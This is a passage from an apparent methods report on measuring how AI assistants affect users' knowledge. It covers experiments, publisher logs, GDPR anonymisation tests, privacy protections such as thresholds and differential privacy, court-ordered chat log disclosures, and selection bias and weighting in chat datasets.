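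Chu and colleagues labelled each message and estimated how likely each chatbot was to give advice, ask a question, agree or push back after a given kind of message. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions, a change that a single prompt could not have revealed. The labels are less reliable for disagreement, because the model that assigned them found only about a third of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back or referred someone to outside help.

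The same design would suit political topics. Researchers could ask volunteers to discuss an election with an assistant every week and check whether it corrected false claims less often as the conversations went on. Paying and supervising volunteers for a month costs much more than sending prompts, so such a study would cover fewer topics than an ordinary audit.

### Experiments on belief

An audit can show that an assistant gives wrong answers, but not whether anyone believes them. The most direct way to measure a change in belief is a randomised experiment with a quiz before and after. The researcher randomly assigns half the participants to look up a subject with an assistant and half to use a search engine, then repeats the quiz immediately afterwards and again some weeks later, since people may forget what they learned.

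The comparison group determines what the experiment measures. Comparing the assistant's users with people who look up nothing would show whether the assistant teaches people anything, but not whether it teaches them better than a search engine does. The quiz should also include questions that the assistant is known to get wrong, because the average score can rise even if some people pick up a false belief.

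A version of the formula for comparing click rates gives the number of people needed. With $d$ as the difference between the groups in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people's scores vary, the number in each group is:

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

To detect a small difference of 0.1 standard deviations, she would need about 1,570 people in each group. Adjusting for each person's score on the first quiz reduces that number. If scores on the two quizzes have a correlation of 0.7, she needs about 800 in each group.

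Real habits make the experiment harder. If participants do the task at home, some of those assigned to the search engine will ask an assistant anyway. Others will ignore the instruction to use one. The researcher can correct for this if she records what people did:

$$\text{effect of using the assistant} = \frac{\text{difference in average scores}}{\text{difference in the share who used the assistant}}$$

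Suppose that 60% of one group and 20% of the other used an assistant, and that their average scores differ by two points. The effect of using the assistant is then 2 / 0.4, or five points, among people whose behaviour depended on the instruction. Because the groups' usage differs by only 40 percentage points, the researcher needs 6.25 times as many people (1 / 0.4²) as she would if everyone followed the instructions, which raises 800 in each group to 5,000. She could avoid this by having participants do the task in a laboratory or on a web page that she controls, but people may read more carefully when they know that someone is watching.

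Researchers can run experiments with thousands of voters. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 voters and an AI voter guide during the 2024 election cycle. The researchers preregistered it, meaning they recorded their plan in advance. An experiment that split a sample that size into two equal groups could detect a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations without using scores from an initial quiz. The researchers also plan to compare their tool, VoteMate, with leading AI models on accuracy, neutrality and the kinds of election questions each will answer.

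Researchers can benefit from combining an audit with an experiment. If voters' views change after they use an assistant, the audit helps show whether they learned something true. Results from a tool that researchers built for voters may not apply to ChatGPT, which answers questions on any subject and often adds its own suggestions. An experiment on ChatGPT would be closer to ordinary use, but OpenAI could update the product partway through, so researchers should save every answer participants receive.

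### Publishers' server logs

Website logs provide another partial record. When an assistant opens a web page to answer someone's question, it usually identifies itself to the website, and the site's server logs the request. If the person then clicks through to the page, the server often logs which assistant sent them. A publisher can easily collect both records, and an outside researcher needs only the publisher's agreement to use them.

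In *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) did this at their employer, Glasp, which publishes summaries of YouTube videos. Over four weeks in October and November 2026, they matched ChatGPT's requests for tens of thousands of pages with the visits that assistants sent to the same pages. Pages with an article drew between 1.7 and 2.7 times as many of these visits as pages without one.

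Glasp's data don't prove that writing an article brings visitors, because Glasp had mostly written articles for pages already in demand, including from assistants. The count of visits is also too low, because the logs leave out anyone who didn't pass the site's check that visitors are human. Watanabe and Nakayashiki published ratios but withheld the number of visits, so other researchers can't calculate how many requests from ChatGPT it takes to produce one reader.

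Glasp's network provider keeps these records for only about a week. Publishers who want to measure the effect of a new AI feature therefore have to start saving their logs before it launches.

The Italian newspapers that complained about AI Overviews could also pool their logs to compare visits from Google before and after the feature reached Italy, and see whether small papers lost more than large ones. The logs would not show which searches had an Overview, and a before-and-after comparison would also pick up other changes, such as a quieter news year, as it would with Google's own click records. Watanabe and Nakayashiki cite a study that accounted for other changes by using the staggered introduction of Overviews and comparing Wikipedia's language editions. It estimated that Overviews had reduced search traffic to English Wikipedia.

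## Protecting the people in the data

The best records for measuring epistemic effects would be whole conversations with assistants, linked to the same people over months. They would also reveal more about those people than almost any other data a researcher could hold. A donated chat history may include the donor's diagnosis, salary and an argument with a sister who had no say in the donation. Researchers and companies can reduce the risk in several ways, but each removes or blurs information that a study might need.

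### Why chat logs are harder to anonymise than posts

Removing names doesn't make a record anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users for researchers to study. It had replaced each username with a number, but the number still linked all of that person's searches. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon traced one number to a widow in Georgia, who had searched for landscapers in her town and for people with her surname.

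Public posts are hard to anonymise too. Anyone who pastes a quoted post into a search engine may find its author. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025) argues that true anonymisation is unachievable for social media data, because people's connections and communities can identify them without their names. But exposing the author of a public post mostly reveals what they had already published, while a chat log contains things the user may have told nobody else.

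Conversations are also harder to anonymize than web searches because they are longer. One way to protect people who search the web is to delete every search that contains a rare word, since rare words include names, addresses and passwords. If one word in 200 were rare enough to be rejected and rare words fell at random, a four-word search would pass this filter 98% of the time, but a 1,000-word conversation would pass less than 1% of the time. Real rare words cluster together, so more conversations would survive, but the filter would still delete most of the long ones. Deleting only the rare words would keep more conversations, but the remaining common words could still identify someone, such as the only nurse in a small town who has twins and is getting divorced.

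### What the GDPR requires of the researcher

The GDPR applies to anyone who holds data about identifiable people, even if those people made the data public. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, covers the three main duties in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026).

Researchers first need a legal basis. Universities can often rely on the public interest, if EU or national law gives them the task of doing research. A non-profit group without such a mandate would normally use legitimate interest, which means weighing the value of the study against the interests of the people in the data. The EDPB lets researchers give scientific value considerable weight, but they must also consider what people reasonably expect. That makes chat logs harder to justify than posts, because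 few people expect an outsider to read what they type to ChatGPT. Consent is the third option and the natural one for data donation.

Researchers need a further justification to use data that reveals people's political opinions, health or religion, even if these can only be deduced from it. This affects most research on elections. The EDPB accepts a study of opinions that politicians have posted publicly, because the politicians clearly chose to publish them, but that reasoning doesn't cover private chats. Researchers who collect donated chats can ask the donors for explicit consent. Researchers who get conversations from a company usually can't contact the users, so they would need an EU or national law that permits the study.

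The second duty is an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people in the data. Oh and colleagues call it effectively mandatory for AI research on social media, because such projects tend to be large, combine datasets and use new technology. The researcher has to describe what she will do with the data, show that this use is necessary and proportionate, and explain how she will reduce the risks. She should update the assessment as the project changes. The EDPB also wants researchers to consider harms such as discrimination, and effects on relatives and friends.

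The third duty, data minimisation, means using no more personal data than the study needs. Researchers should use anonymous data if that is enough, and otherwise pseudonymise the data by replacing names with codes and keeping the key separate. They may use directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. A study that compares people's quiz scores at two dates needs a code for each person, so its data remain personal and the GDPR still applies. Researchers must not tell participants that such data are anonymous.

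### Three tests for anonymous data

Truly anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, so researchers and companies both have a reason to claim that their data are anonymous. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) contain three tests for checking this. The guidelines are a draft, and the public could comment on them until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

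- **No record isolation.** No combination of details in the data may be unique to one person. A file of whole conversations fails almost automatically, since hardly any two are alike.
- **No linkage.** Nobody may be able to match a record to other data about the same person, as Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026) puts it in plainer terms than the draft. A donated chat that includes a paragraph from the user's public blog fails.
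- **No inference.** Nobody may be able to deduce something specific and meaningful about an individual from the data.

Data that pass all three tests count as anonymous. If they fail one, they need further analysis, because they may still be anonymous if nobody is reasonably likely to use the weakness to single someone out.

The inference test applies to totals as well as to individual records. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. Another report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them earn €480,000 together, so the sixth earns €70,000. General findings remain anonymous even if people use them to guess about individuals. The EDPB gives the example "Green is a popular colour", from which someone might guess that Connor likes green. A researcher can therefore publish the finding that users of AI summaries often misremember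 voting deadlines, even if readers then suspect that a neighbour has done so.

Whether data are anonymous can depend on who holds them. If OpenAI gave a researcher extracts that she had no realistic way to trace, they could be anonymous for her but personal data for OpenAI, which could look up the accounts. A contract that forbids her to identify anyone helps, but the EDPB accepts contracts only as a supplement to changes in the data. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification easier, and recommends that holders reassess their data periodically. This advice is hard to follow once thousands of people have downloaded a dataset.

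### What each protection costs

| Protection | How it works | Cost to the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Secure environment | The researcher analyses records on a controlled system and takes out only approved results | Outside software and data are hard to bring in, and other teams can't easily repeat the analysis |
| Minimum group size | The company withholds any result that covers too few people or conversations | Rare behaviour, small places and minority languages disappear |
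| Added noise (differential privacy) | The company changes each figure by a small random amount | Small counts become unreliable, and each extra question adds error |
| Results without raw text | The researcher receives counts and descriptions but no conversations | Outsiders can't check the labels or sort the conversations again |

A secure environment preserves the most detail because it can hold complete records. It limits who can read them but doesn't make them anonymous, so the GDPR duties still apply. Its rules can also prevent some studies, as Meta's and TikTok's limits on combining data can.

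**Minimum group sizes.** Google's search data give an unusually clear measure of how much information a minimum group size can remove. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, Google has offered rival search engines a dataset of searches since 2024. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026) explains that Google included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed it over 13 months. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) reports that this rule left out more than 99% of distinct searches and 42% of total search volume. A researcher using the dataset could still have seen the most common searches, but almost none about a village council or a local hospital.

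The same thing can happen to conversations. Suppose that Anthropic Insights, the tool that returns only grouped results, reported a group only if it contained at least 1,000 conversations. Anthropic doesn't give the real minimum in the appendix on its pilot. Each of the pilot's samples had about 250,000 conversations, so any behaviour in fewer than 0.4% of them (1,000 / 250,000) would disappear from the results.

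If election questions made up 0.5% of conversations, as in the earlier example, there would be 1,250 of them, only just enough to be kept. The 125 about postal ballots would be dropped, and the researcher could no longer calculate how often Claude misleads voters overall. The severe cases of reality distortion that Sharma and colleagues found in 0.076% of conversations would also be dropped, since a sample of this size would contain about 190.

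A larger sample solves the problem without lowering the threshold. To find 1,000 questions about postal ballots, Anthropic would have to analyse 2 million conversations, which would cost roughly $980 at its 2024 price. Researchers should negotiate the sample size as well as the threshold. They should also avoid splitting the data too finely, because the threshold applies to combinations of categories too. A behaviour in 2% of conversations gives 5,000 cases, but dividing them evenly among ten kinds of task leaves only 500 in each group, below the threshold of 1,000.

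**Recovering withheld counts.** Outsiders can sometimes work out a withheld count from the published ones. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations sorted by the user's frustration. If 70% are "low" and 29% are "medium", the one conversation left must be "high", even though the tool withheld that category. The same subtraction would reveal the 125 questions about postal ballots if every conversation had a category and no other category was missing. The usual remedy is to withhold a second category, so that outsiders can work out only the sum of the two, but the researcher then loses another result.

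Anthropic treats a recovered count as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person or small group, or an organisation's private plans. That seems right for 125 strangers among millions of users, but it would be wrong for a small group whose members are known. In another of the EDPB's examples, a manager learns that the whole team answered a survey and that nobody gave more than three out of five, and so knows that every member is critical without seeing any individual form.

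**Added noise.** Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change a published result. For each person, and for every possible result:

$$P(\text{result with her data}) \le e^{\varepsilon} \times P(\text{result without her data})$$

In differential privacy, a smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, including one person's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely as it would be without that data. The EDPB proposes a similar comparison for the inference test, checking whether an inference about someone still works after that person's records are removed.

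For a count, the company can add random noise with a standard deviation of √2 × k / ε, where k is the largest number of conversations that one person can contribute. If k is 20 and ε is 1, the standard deviation is about 28. The count of 125 questions about postal ballots would then be reported as 125 plus or minus 28, which is imprecise but still useful. To enforce the limit, however, the company must leave out some of its heaviest users' conversations.

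The noise grows with the number of questions, because all of them share the same ε. The Stanford group asked 17 questions of its sample. If ε were divided among them in the simplest way, the standard deviation would rise to about 480. The count of 125 would be meaningless, and even the total of 1,250 election questions could easily be off by a third. A category with 180,000 conversations would barely change. Adding noise therefore suits studies with a few well-chosen questions, while thresholds are more practical for exploring many subjects.

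Withholding the raw text protects users, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the labels that Insights assigns. Even in Anthropic's original validation, which covered only topics, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. A company could let a vetted researcher read a few hundred conversations in a secure environment to check their labels, and give her only grouped results for the rest.

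### The Imperial College audit

Before publishing the data from its pilot, Anthropic gave the data to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, along with a threat model listing the harms and attackers it wanted to guard against. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more, to try to identify users or cause any of the listed harms.

Anthropic listed four privacy risks. An attacker might link a named person to their use of Claude, learn a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, attribute a fact to a small group such as one local congregation, or expose an organisation's unannounced plans. Anthropic assumed the attacker is an outsider who knows how Insights works, can use any public information and has the most capable AI models. It also adopted the European Data Protection Board's three tests. It set no fixed threshold for when a group is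 too small, because narrowing a finding to twenty people who like swimming matters much less than narrowing it to twenty who want to end a relationship.

The Imperial team identified no users and caused none of the four harms. It did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project with high confidence, because Claude's description of the group had kept distinctive phrases from the software. The link exposed nobody, since many unrelated people use the project, but it showed that Claude's summaries can retain details of the original text. Anthropic plans to change how Claude writes these summaries.

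This is good evidence that an outsider with a modest budget can't easily find a person in the published results. It is weaker evidence about the tool alone, because Anthropic's staff had already reviewed every description by hand, and they may not be able to do that for many more studies. The threat model also doesn't cover the security of Anthropic's own systems, where the conversations remain.

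Anthropic argues that an attacker would gain little by combining several studies, because each draws a new random sample. That argument may not hold for studies that follow people over time to measure changes in belief. Anthropic says it would reconsider the argument if it supported such research. These studies would need a new threat model, and probably a longer audit.

### Two forced disclosures

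Courts sometimes require companies to keep or hand over records despite the companies' own rules. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The general requirement to keep logs ended in September 2025. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other news publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

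The second case is the Digital Markets Act. Because few rivals wanted Google's first dataset, the European Commission decided in July 2026 exactly what Google must share and how. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer whom the Commission paid to help, explains the filters in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*.

| | ChatGPT logs | Google search records |
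|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Court order in a copyright case | Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act |
| Amount | One sample of 20 million | Continuing supply, up to five years for each recipient |
| What recipients see | Whole conversations | Single searches, or up to three when a user refines a search |
| What the company removes | Identifying details | Identifiers, exact times, searches with rare words, and the longest 5% of searches |
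| Recipients | The publishers' lawyers and experts | Search engines, and chatbots that search the web |
| Safeguards on use | Protective order from the court | Independent audits before access and every year |

Google's filter treats a word or name as rare if fewer than 50 people searched for it in the past year. Google must also generalise each user's location and device until at least 1,000 people share the same combination of location, device and language. According to the European Commission, 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

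The search records are much closer to anonymous than the ChatGPT sample. Their first filter breaks up the kind of search history that identified the AOL user, whereas the ChatGPT sample keeps each conversation whole and relies mainly on restricting who can read it. The GDPR still covers the search records, because the anonymisation protects searchers but not the people they search for. In the Commission's example, a search for the footballer Kylian Mbappé keeps his name.

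Neither disclosure helps researchers directly. If 0.5% of the 20 million ChatGPT conversations concerned elections, the sample would include 100,000 of them, but the lawyers received the sample as evidence for the lawsuit. Recipients of Google's records may use them only to improve their search engines. Researchers would also struggle to reuse the filters. Talus (2026), who chairs the EDPB, told the Commission that the draft measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances. The measures would also spoil a study like AlgorithmWatch's by removing most of the links between one person's searches, and with them most of the evidence on whether people who saw an AI Overview kept searching.

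### Is privacy a pretext?

Oh and colleagues write that platforms increasingly cite privacy to restrict access to their data. The strongest evidence of this is Google's first dataset, which left out between 90% and 100% of distinct searches, according to the Commission. Desfontaines considers the dataset almost useless for improving a search engine and says that Google "could have done much better if they wanted to" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*). Google had a commercial reason not to, since the data would help its competitors. It has appealed against the Commission's decision, arguing that the anonymisation is insufficient (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

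But Google's objections had substance, even if its motives were selfish. The Next Web's *Google’s top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU its data-sharing plan can be reversed in two hours* reports the scientist's warning that an attacker could reverse the anonymisation in the Commission's April draft in that time. An independent researcher, Lukasz Olejnik, raised similar concerns. So did an employee of Brave, a rival search engine that stood to gain from the data, according to TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative and not in the spirit of complying with this regulation* (2026). The April draft required groups of only 50 users with the same location and device, and the final version raised this to 1,000.

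Past leaks show that the danger is real, but not all of them involved research. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. In August 2025 it emerged that search engines had indexed several hundred thousand Grok conversations that users had shared by link. Both failures came from the companies' own products. The AOL release and the Cambridge Analytica case did involve research, and in both the records left the company's control. AOL's were on the open web, where anyone could copy them. A secure environment would have prevented much of the damage, so these cases are a better argument against handing out files than against research access itself.

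A more useful sign of pretext is whether the company offers another way to answer the question. In the copyright case, OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only the relevant ones, since it considered more than 99.99% of them irrelevant. This would have protected most users, but it would have let the defendant run the search for evidence against itself. Some platforms have suggested a similar arrangement for research.

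Researchers can at least ask what each protection removed. Search engines that receive Google's data must pass external audits, but DuckDuckGo, a Google rival, has asked who checks the figures Google reports about its own filters, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*. A company could publish the share of records each filter deleted, by language and broad subject, without exposing anyone. Researchers would then know which groups were missing from their results, and regulators could see whether a filter deleted more than privacy required.

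## Checking whether the sample represents the users

Privacy filters are one reason a researcher's records differ from ordinary use, but users and companies also leave out data for other reasons. Selection bias is the error caused by differences between the people or records in a sample and those left out. Collecting more records in the same way does not remove it.

### Where selection enters

A researcher who wants to know what share of AI users ask their assistants about elections excludes some users when she chooses which services to study. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that their donated ChatGPT histories miss anyone who mainly reaches AI through Gemini, a search engine or an assistant inside WhatsApp. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations that users shared by public link, covers several assistants, but over 70% of its conversations come from ChatGPT and under 1% from Claude.

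The company then decides which accounts to include. Anthropic's pilot left out business customers, and OpenAI's Signals leaves out people who opted out of training. Those people are probably more worried about privacy than other users, and outsiders can't tell whether they also ask different questions.

Consent narrows the sample further. Of the 300 people who donated data to Karnam and colleagues, 61% were men, 30% paid for ChatGPT Plus and only four were 65 or older. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donors do paid online tasks, and many are students. In India, work accounted for 18.5% of the donors' conversations, compared with 27% in OpenAI's global figures. Earning money online was one of the largest topics in India and Pakistan, but the researchers think their recruitment may have inflated its share.

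Studies that count conversations instead of people also give heavy users more weight. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donors averaged 162 conversations each, but the median donor had only 60. These figures imply that the most active quarter of donors supplied over half of all the conversations, so a finding that 5% of the conversations concern elections would mostly describe that quarter.

Some conversations are removed before researchers can sample them. A donor can delete an embarrassing chat before exporting her history. One release of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a free chatbot, leaves out those flagged as toxic, which would be a serious gap in a study of political abuse.

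Companies also choose the researchers and the questions. Anthropic picked groups it already knew, and OpenAI asked for research on economics. These choices don't necessarily distort any single estimate, but they help explain why the published studies contain so little about news and elections.

### How a small imbalance ruins a large sample

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, worked out exactly how far selection moves an average. In words, the formula from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, is:

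$$\text{error} = \text{correlation between being sampled and the outcome} \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \text{standard deviation of the outcome}$$

In symbols:

$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

The left side is the sample average minus the true average. N is the number of users, n is the number in the sample, and σ measures how much the outcome varies among all users. The correlation ρ would be zero if people with the outcome were as likely to be in the sample as people without it. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the sample was obtained, provided the recorded values are correct. It does not include errors made by an AI classifier or detector.

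Suppose a service has 100 million users, 1 million of them let researchers use their conversations, and half of all users have asked the assistant about the news. If the correlation between sharing conversations and having asked about the news is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. The sample would put the share at 52.5% instead of 50%. The million volunteers would therefore give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 400 users typically does.

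The usual margin of error for a million people is 0.1 percentage points, so the researcher would be almost certain of a wrong answer. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

A correlation of 0.005 reflects a tiny difference in behaviour. The table shows the opt-in rates that would produce several correlations in this example.

| Opt-in rate among people who asked about the news | Opt-in rate among everyone else | Correlation | Error | Random sample of equal accuracy |
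|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01% | 0.99% | 0.001 | 0.5 points | 10,000 |
| 1.05% | 0.95% | 0.005 | 2.5 points | 400 |
| 1.10% | 0.90% | 0.01 | 5 points | 100 |
| 1.20% | 0.80% | 0.02 | 10 points | 25 |

The case in the last row is plausible, because people who follow the news may be slightly more willing to help researchers, or slightly more suspicious of them.

A larger sample helps only if it covers a large share of the users, and even then it helps less than one might expect. If half of all users opted in, but the rate was 52.5% among those who asked about the news and 47.5% among the rest, the sample of 50 million would be only about as accurate as a random sample of 400 users.

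The researcher can't use her own data to calculate the correlation between opting in and what she is measuring, because everyone in her sample opted in. She can only borrow a value from a case where the true result later became known. Meng calculated one for a large survey taken before the 2016 US presidential election. Trump supporters were slightly less likely than others to report their choice, and the correlation between reporting and supporting Trump was about −0.005. That survey was meant to be representative, so a sample of people who ticked a consent box could easily be worse.

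Surveys about COVID-19 vaccination provide a clearer case because official records showed how many people had been vaccinated. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with those records. By May 2021, a survey of about 250,000 Facebook users a week overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points. Its April estimate was only about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten adults. A US Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 answers per round was 14 points too high in May. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, was off by 4.2 points then, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

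### How chat datasets differ

No official record shows what people ask assistants, but researchers can compare datasets. WildChat has been the most useful to test because so many studies rely on it. Karnam and colleagues found that its conversations are much shorter than those in donated histories and end sooner. Even among WildChat's heavy users, the average conversation lasted 0.4 hours, compared with 16.6 hours for the donors, some of whom probably came back to the same chat for weeks. WildChat therefore has little data for studying how an assistant's influence builds up over a long conversation.

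Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat's users with about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users most resembled the most active Copilot users. Even among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, and programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%.

The two datasets also showed opposite trends in how often people used AI to research a complex question. The share of Copilot conversations in which they did so rose from 12.7% to 19.2% between April and September 2024. In WildChat it fell from 22.7% to 11.3%, though over a longer period that began in 2023. A researcher's conclusion about whether people were turning to AI for research would have depended on which dataset they had.

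Part of WildChat isn't conversation. From about September 2024, many prompts followed identical templates for jobs such as translation, which suggests that people had connected programs to the free chatbot. Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, because it was attached to a search engine and Hicke and Tomlinson studied only its English interface. Some of the difference between WildChat and Copilot therefore comes from the products rather than their users.

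Researchers can easily mistake a dataset's peculiarities for facts about the users it is meant to represent. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) compares 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia with OpenAI's global Signals data. Work accounted for 61.1% of the Australian conversations and 37.3% of the global ones. Requests to produce something, such as a text or a translation, made up 74.8% in Australia and 39.8% globally. Ma and colleagues suggest that these differences may reflect a local profile, but warn that the comparison is not controlled.

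Ma and colleagues' figures for other countries suggest that WildChat is the main cause of the high work share. The share in WildChat's samples was 53.0% for Canada, 51.0% for the United States, 40.9% for Britain and 83.8% for China. These shares and Australia's are all above OpenAI's global figure, which is unlikely to be chance. Ma and colleagues also report that self-expression, which includes small talk and role play, grew from under 10% of Australian conversations for most of 2024 to 60% in June 2025. The automated traffic that Hicke and Tomlinson found makes trends from those months doubtful.

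Anthropic found in its pilot that WildChat contains more casual use than Claude's traffic. WildChat seems too work-heavy to represent ChatGPT's traffic and too casual to represent Claude's. Whether a sample is representative depends on which users the researcher wants to describe.

LMSYS-Chat-1M, another popular collection, is also biased because its conversations come from a public site where people try out AI models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes them as shorter than WildChat's, with more odd test cases. People testing whether a model can be fooled about an election will ask different questions from voters who want to know where to vote.

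### Weighting and its limits

The standard remedy is weighting. The researcher gives more weight to people from underrepresented groups and less to people from overrepresented ones, until the weighted sample matches known population totals.

For example, suppose that 30% of donors pay for ChatGPT but only 5% of all users do, and that 12% of paying donors and 4% of other donors ask about elections. The unweighted share is 6.4% (0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 4%), and the weighted share is 4.4% (0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 4%). The weighted share is better if paying donors ask about elections as often as paying users who didn't donate, but weighting can't test that assumption.

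Weighting also reduces precision. The weights in this example vary enough that 300 donors give about as much precision as 230 equally weighted donors. In Meng's formula, uneven weights multiply the error by a factor of at least 1. Here the factor is about 1.14, so weighting reduces the error only if it cuts the correlation by more than about 12%.

Researchers often lack the information they need for weighting. *RAW* (2026), a paper on how users react when a model refuses a request, notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M has no dates or user identifiers, so nobody can adjust for either. WildChat has dates and a rough identifier, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that its users are anonymous and their demographics are unknown. Researchers can match WildChat to a population by country and language but not by age or education.

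She could weight by subject instead, but Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, give reason to doubt this would be enough. They trained a program to guess which of seven datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. They then took pairs of datasets and selected conversations so that both had the same mix of subjects, tasks, follow-ups and lengths. This lowered the program's accuracy by only 3 to 6 points, to between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

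Most differences between the datasets therefore lie outside the categories a researcher would normally weight by. Some may be harmless, such as differences in phrasing unrelated to whether people believe what they read, but she can't tell in advance which ones are harmless for her question.

Suh and Chang also tried the reverse, selecting conversations that the program scored alike. This removed much of the difference in subjects and tasks without using those categories. A company could train such a program on its own traffic and give a researcher a score for each of her donated conversations. She could then base weights on the scores without seeing the company's records.

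### Population totals, second samples and bounds

A company can help a lot by releasing a few totals, which are far less sensitive than conversations. The most useful would be the number of users and conversations by country, age group and type of account, the spread of conversations per user, and the opt-in rate in each group. The researcher should also ask for one total close to her subject and leave it out of the weighting, so that she can check the weighted sample against it. OpenAI's Signals already supplies some such totals. A sample that matches on one total may still differ on others. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donors sought information about as often as OpenAI's users, but their share of work conversations in India was well below the global figure.

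A researcher who can't get totals can compare two samples that are likely to be wrong for different reasons. A survey that asks randomly chosen adults whether they used an assistant for election information is limited by what they remember. Donated histories don't depend on memory, but they come only from people who chose to take part. If the survey gives 12% and the histories give 14%, both estimates become more believable. Comparing donors from Prolific with donors from Clickworker would be a weaker test, because both sites recruit people who do paid tasks online, so the two samples could agree and be wrong in the same way.

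When combining sources, a researcher should give a small random sample much more weight than its size suggests. In the news example, a random sample of 1,000 users would give a more accurate estimate than the million volunteers if nearly everyone invited took part.

She can also report a range. Suppose 80% of users are in the data and 5% of them ask about elections. If none of the missing users do, the true share is 4%, and if all of them do, it is 24%. This range requires no assumption about the missing users, but it is too wide to be of much use. With only 1% of users in the data, it would run from almost 0% to 99%.

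Under the modest assumption that missing users are between half and twice as likely to ask about elections as those in the data, the range narrows to 4.5% to 6% with 80% coverage and 2.5% to 10% with 1% coverage. Readers who find the assumption too generous can replace it with their own, which they can't do with a single weighted figure.

### Signs that weighting has failed

The vaccination surveys were all weighted, and the two large ones still failed. The Census Bureau's survey matched the population on age, sex, race, education and state, and was 14 points off anyway. Several warning signs can show a researcher that her weights have not worked:

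- **The weighted sample misses a total that she kept out of the weights.** It is especially worrying if the gap grows. The Facebook survey was only a few points off in January 2021 and 17 points off by mid-May.
- **Two weighted samples of the same population disagree.** In March 2021, the Facebook survey's state estimates of willingness to be vaccinated were on average 8.5 points below the Census Bureau's.
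- **A few people carry the result.** If 10% of ChatGPT users were 65 or older, each of Karnam and colleagues' four donors of that age would count for 2.5% of the weighted estimate. One retired politician among them could noticeably change it.
- **The answer moves when she adds another sensible variable.** The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points.
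- **A program can still tell the weighted sample from the target.** This requires some records from the target population, so the company would usually have to run the test.

Finding none of these signs is weaker evidence than finding them, because a sample can match every available total and still misrepresent users' beliefs.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what a biased sample is still good for. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the team that ran one of the large vaccination surveys, argues that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose, and that Meng's correlation does not show whether a survey can track trends. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) similarly argues that such surveys may still reveal differences between groups. That can be true if the bias is the same for every group and stays constant.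 In the vaccination surveys the bias grew over time, and the large surveys ranked the states poorly in March 2021, though they did much better by May.

Researchers who track how the same donors change over time, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did with long-term users, don't need a representative sample, but their findings describe only those donors. For example, a researcher who quizzes donors twice about current events can learn whether their knowledge changed. To conclude that ChatGPT's users in general know more or less than before, she would also have to show that people who never donated changed in the same way.

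## Checking whether the company has shaped the data

A sample can match a service's users perfectly and still mislead if the company left out part of their records or changed the service during the study. The company may have made an honest mistake in preparing the data, or changed its system for its own reasons. It may also have chosen which data to supply so that the service looked better to outsiders than it did to users. Choosing data this way is a form of gaming, which means changing a system, its data or its reporting so that a study shows something other than ordinary operation. The best-documented cases come from social media.

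### A dataset without half the users

Facebook gave academics a very large dataset about links through a research consortium called Social Science One. For every link that people had publicly shared at least 100 times since January 2017, the dataset contained the number of views, clicks, shares and reactions, broken down by country, age, gender and political leaning.

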